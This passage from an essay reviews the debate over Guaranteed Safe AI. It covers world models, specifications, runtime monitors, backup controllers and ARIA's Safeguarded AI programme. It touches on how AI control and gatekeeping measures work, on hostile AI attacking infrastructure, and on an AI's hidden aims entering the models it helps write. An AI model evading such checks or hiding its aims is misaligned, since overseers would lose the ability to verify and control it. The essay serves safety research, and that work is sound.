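2. They won't get strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model, which include most of the threats that worry people. To judge whether a chatbot's reply will spread misinformation, for example, a model would have to cover whoever might read it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context.
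3. They won't have the detailed measurements that an accurate model needs as its starting point. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and ended up with 1.4 petabytes of data.
4. AI won't help enough with models and specifications until it is superintelligent, which would be too late.
5. A proof about a design doesn't establish that the machine in front of somebody matches the design, so people would also need intensive and continuous inspections.

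His main example for the first limitation is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify the design of a computer system that helped the rover land. The tool covered every state the design could reach from permitted inputs. This guaranteed something about the onboard design, but nothing about the physical landing or even about whether the computer had a defective transistor.

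Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%, which would be worthwhile but far from a guarantee that the spacecraft will land. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the engineers had verified S, but most of the risk came from W.

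Hatfield-Dodds reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on random inputs, and he supports formal verification as one method among several. One of his objections is that engineers can't verify a neural network with billions of parameters. Ammann and Omohundro accept this for large models, but reply that they want to check the AI's output, not the AI itself. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the output is itself a neural network, such as a controller for a power station.

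His objection to the world model is more serious. He thinks people who try to solve the problem by adding one have "just moved it around a bit", because they still need to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly which threats to worry about and why. The password example partly supports him, since the crucial step was to think of a clock. But it also shows a benefit of writing the model down, because a colleague who reads a two-line threat model may notice that time is missing.

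He also doubts that people will settle for AI that only supplies verified tools, because ordinary machine learning will do better at many tasks and anybody can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Turning a tool into an agent this way would defeat a policy of checking the tool once and then letting people use it however they like, but not a gatekeeper that verifies every action before it takes effect.

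A commenter on Dickson's critique accepted some of his points against Tegmark and Omohundro, but complained that he treated the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues as the same as theirs. The commenter pointed to the narrow examples in the Dalrymple proposal, such as the synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept proven limits on the probability of harm, so they don't require a failure rate of zero.

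The complaint is only partly fair, because another example in the same paper calls for a system that rejects any sequence people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. That example is closer to the wide claim than to the narrow one, so Dickson was entitled to criticize it.

### Models that allow for more than can happen

Ammann replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in 2025. She claimed only that Guaranteed Safe AI deserved serious investment, not that it would certainly work or would remove every risk from AI.

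Her answer to the first and third limitations is that a model can be inexact and still support a valid proof. Let Real(y) be everything that can happen after the AI hands over output y, and let Model(y) be everything the model allows. The model is a sound overapproximation if

Real(y) ⊆ Model(y).

If every outcome in Model(y) is acceptable, then every outcome in Real(y) is acceptable too.

Using a cautious model means rejecting some safe outputs. For example, suppose the temperature in a refrigerated lorry will stay between 3°C and 5°C, and the model allows anything from 2°C to 7°C. People can prove that a vaccine on board stays below 8°C without knowing the exact temperature anywhere in the lorry. They can't prove that it stays below 6°C, although it will.

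This is a good reply to Dickson's demand for complete measurements. It is weaker against his first limitation, because no proof can establish that the model includes everything that might happen to the real lorry. If the model assumes closed doors and the driver leaves them open, the temperature can rise above 7°C. People could widen the model to allow for open doors, but they might then be unable to prove anything useful for a hot day.

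Overapproximation also doesn't add requirements that are missing from the specification. If light also spoils the vaccine and the specification covers only temperature, using a model that allows for every possible temperature won't protect the vaccine from light.

Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The robot trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and it learned to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody certified how large the simulation's errors could be. The robot shows that a simple model can be good enough for table tennis, but it isn't an example of a sound overapproximation.

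She proposes a runtime monitor for the remaining errors, which compares what happens with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy if the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds liked the monitor but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. The monitor does have to detect the error early enough to prevent harm. An alarm that goes off when a bridge starts to fall is too late, but a thermometer can warn a driver before a vaccine spoils.

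People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model allow for a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier check each one. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. Another reader suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, but said nobody knows a good value for N.

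Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, it should be predictable enough for a useful model. But an attacker needs much less knowledge than a defender. A burglar has to know about only one unlocked window, while someone guaranteeing that no burglar can get in has to know about all of them.

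### Forbidden states and backup controllers

Ammann has several replies to the objection that nobody can write a good enough specification. The first is that the proposal doesn't require formalizing human values. People can list the states that a particular system must avoid and separately specify what it has to achieve. The verifier then has to show that the system reaches its goal without entering a forbidden state.

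For an electricity grid, the forbidden states might include any line carrying more than its rated load. A controller could avoid overloading a line by cutting off a hospital, so people would add "the hospital has no power" to the list. Grid operators have had decades to learn which states to avoid, and a controller that can only open and close switches has a limited number of ways to surprise them. The list could still be incomplete, but writing one for a grid controller is more promising than writing one for Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, which could do nearly anything.

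She also argues that people may not need to verify the advanced AI's safety directly. In the black-box simplex architecture, a simple backup controller stands by while the advanced AI operates. The verifier checks only that the system stays in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety.

Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 65 metres away, and the backup can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The backup needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. After one more second under the AI's control, the car will be 45 metres from the obstacle and can still stop in time, but after two it will be only 25 metres away. The system therefore hands over to the backup after one second, and the car stops with 5 metres to spare.

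The proof covers only the next two seconds and doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI drives. The system can repeat this short check for as long as it runs, which also addresses Dickson's complaint that guarantees might hold only for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI system should have to pass a new check before each period of use, and otherwise shut down or switch to a safe mode.

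The design still depends on a specification, because "recoverable" means that the backup can keep the car out of the forbidden states. If the list of those states covers collisions with obstacles ahead but not with the lorry close behind, the backup may brake and cause the lorry to hit the car. The design also depends on how well the brakes work. On ice that more than halves their effect, to 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 100 metres to stop. Some harms also leave no recoverable state. For example, a backup controller cannot make people forget a patient's medical records after an AI has published them.

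### Finding omissions and showing the specification

Ammann also replies that narrow AI systems could help people find holes in a specification. They could point out its surprising consequences or produce an output that satisfies it but looks wrong. A tool given thousands of accident reports might well suggest the hospital or the lorry behind. This is an advantage over searches confined to the specification's own terms, but if the tool finds nothing, people still can't conclude that the specification is complete.

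She doesn't want AI to write the models by itself, because its mistakes or hidden aims could end up in them. Human experts would write them with AI assistance, and other people would audit the result. Dickson predicted that AI would help too late, and she replied that it was already useful to programmers and was improving quickly at mathematics. Progress since then supports her view on proofs. The evidence is more mixed on specifications, where AI systems now do well for small, self-contained programs but have not yet shown they can do the same for a grid or a human body.

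Ammann's last reply on specifications is that nearly every approach to AI safety has this gap, and that other approaches make it harder to see. In Constitutional AI, for instance, developers train a model with a written list of principles, and nobody can tell exactly how the list will affect its behaviour. Outsiders can inspect and criticize a formal specification. Because IronFleet's developers had written theirs down, researchers were able to find that it didn't require each request to happen exactly once.

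This is a strong argument for preferring an explicit specification to a hidden one of the same quality, but the two may differ in quality. The heating engineer who fits a valve without being told relies on knowledge that appears in no specification, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have picked up some of that knowledge. A system that searches only for outputs that meet φ doesn't use it. The obvious remedy is to combine an AI that has learned ordinary human expectations with a checker that enforces the properties people can state. Ammann also says that Guaranteed Safe AI should work alongside other methods.

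On the fifth limitation, she suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, so that a user can confirm that nobody has swapped either. She agrees with Dickson that this works only if people can trust the hardware too.

### Where the method doesn't fit

Dickson doubted that proofs could do much about biological threats. Ammann responded with another use of overapproximation. If an agent can harm people through a particular route only when a certain step is possible, a cautious model could rule out that step without predicting the whole course of an illness. She accepts that the test would also block some useful treatments.

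The proof could be sound for that route, but it wouldn't show that the agent is harmless, because Dickson had already noted that there were several routes to harm. The specification would have to name the others too, or people would have to show that there are no others.

Ammann considers the method suitable for fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic processes don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable where the result depends on what individual people do. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable.

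That is a large concession, since many people use AI mainly by talking to it. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to explain why the method matters, but retreat to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible. Ammann answers that narrow uses could still reduce the wider danger. A hostile AI would do less damage if it couldn't break into power stations and water supplies, and one method could produce many narrow systems. This is plausible for attacks through software, but such uses wouldn't stop a chatbot from talking somebody into handing over a password.

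Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old. The commenter knew of no researcher who had promised a significant project for 2024, and said that many projects were receiving funding and should serve as tests.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

Some of that funding comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, started the programme with very broad ambitions. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) predicted models that would eventually "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing".

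In April 2025, nine research teams were to work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). By November, ARIA had cancelled a separate plan to train specialized AI systems for its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled plan to the programme's tools.

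ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped its planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, the original aim was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

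In her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives a further reason for the change. She writes that international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with software.

The thesis also gives the specification gap more prominence than the early papers did. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro described writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps, and wanted people to keep control of the specification with help from AI. Ammann now writes that as proofs become plentiful, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit specifications. Another part concerns how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. For models of the climate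 or the economy, she suggests the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which is close to the term Smith wanted to use in 1985.

Neither the thesis nor the web page reports a finished proof from the programme. The most advanced physical project on the page concerns drug supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models, and is now working with companies to test possible uses. The thesis's evidence that verification can withstand attack comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme. Its verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood long attempts by expert attackers to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

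ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which announced the funding call, treats it as an open question whether AI can help people verify industrial software at a useful scale and speed. A further round is open until 31 October 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and may still produce the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds wanted.

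The properties in question are narrow. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification, which rules out whole classes of attack. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. Suppose engineers prove that the firewall at a waterworks lets through only commands signed with an authorized key. Outsiders without a key could no longer send commands through it, a considerable improvement. But if an authorized operator's AI sent a signed command to empty the reservoir, the firewall would correctly let it through, because the command meets the specification.
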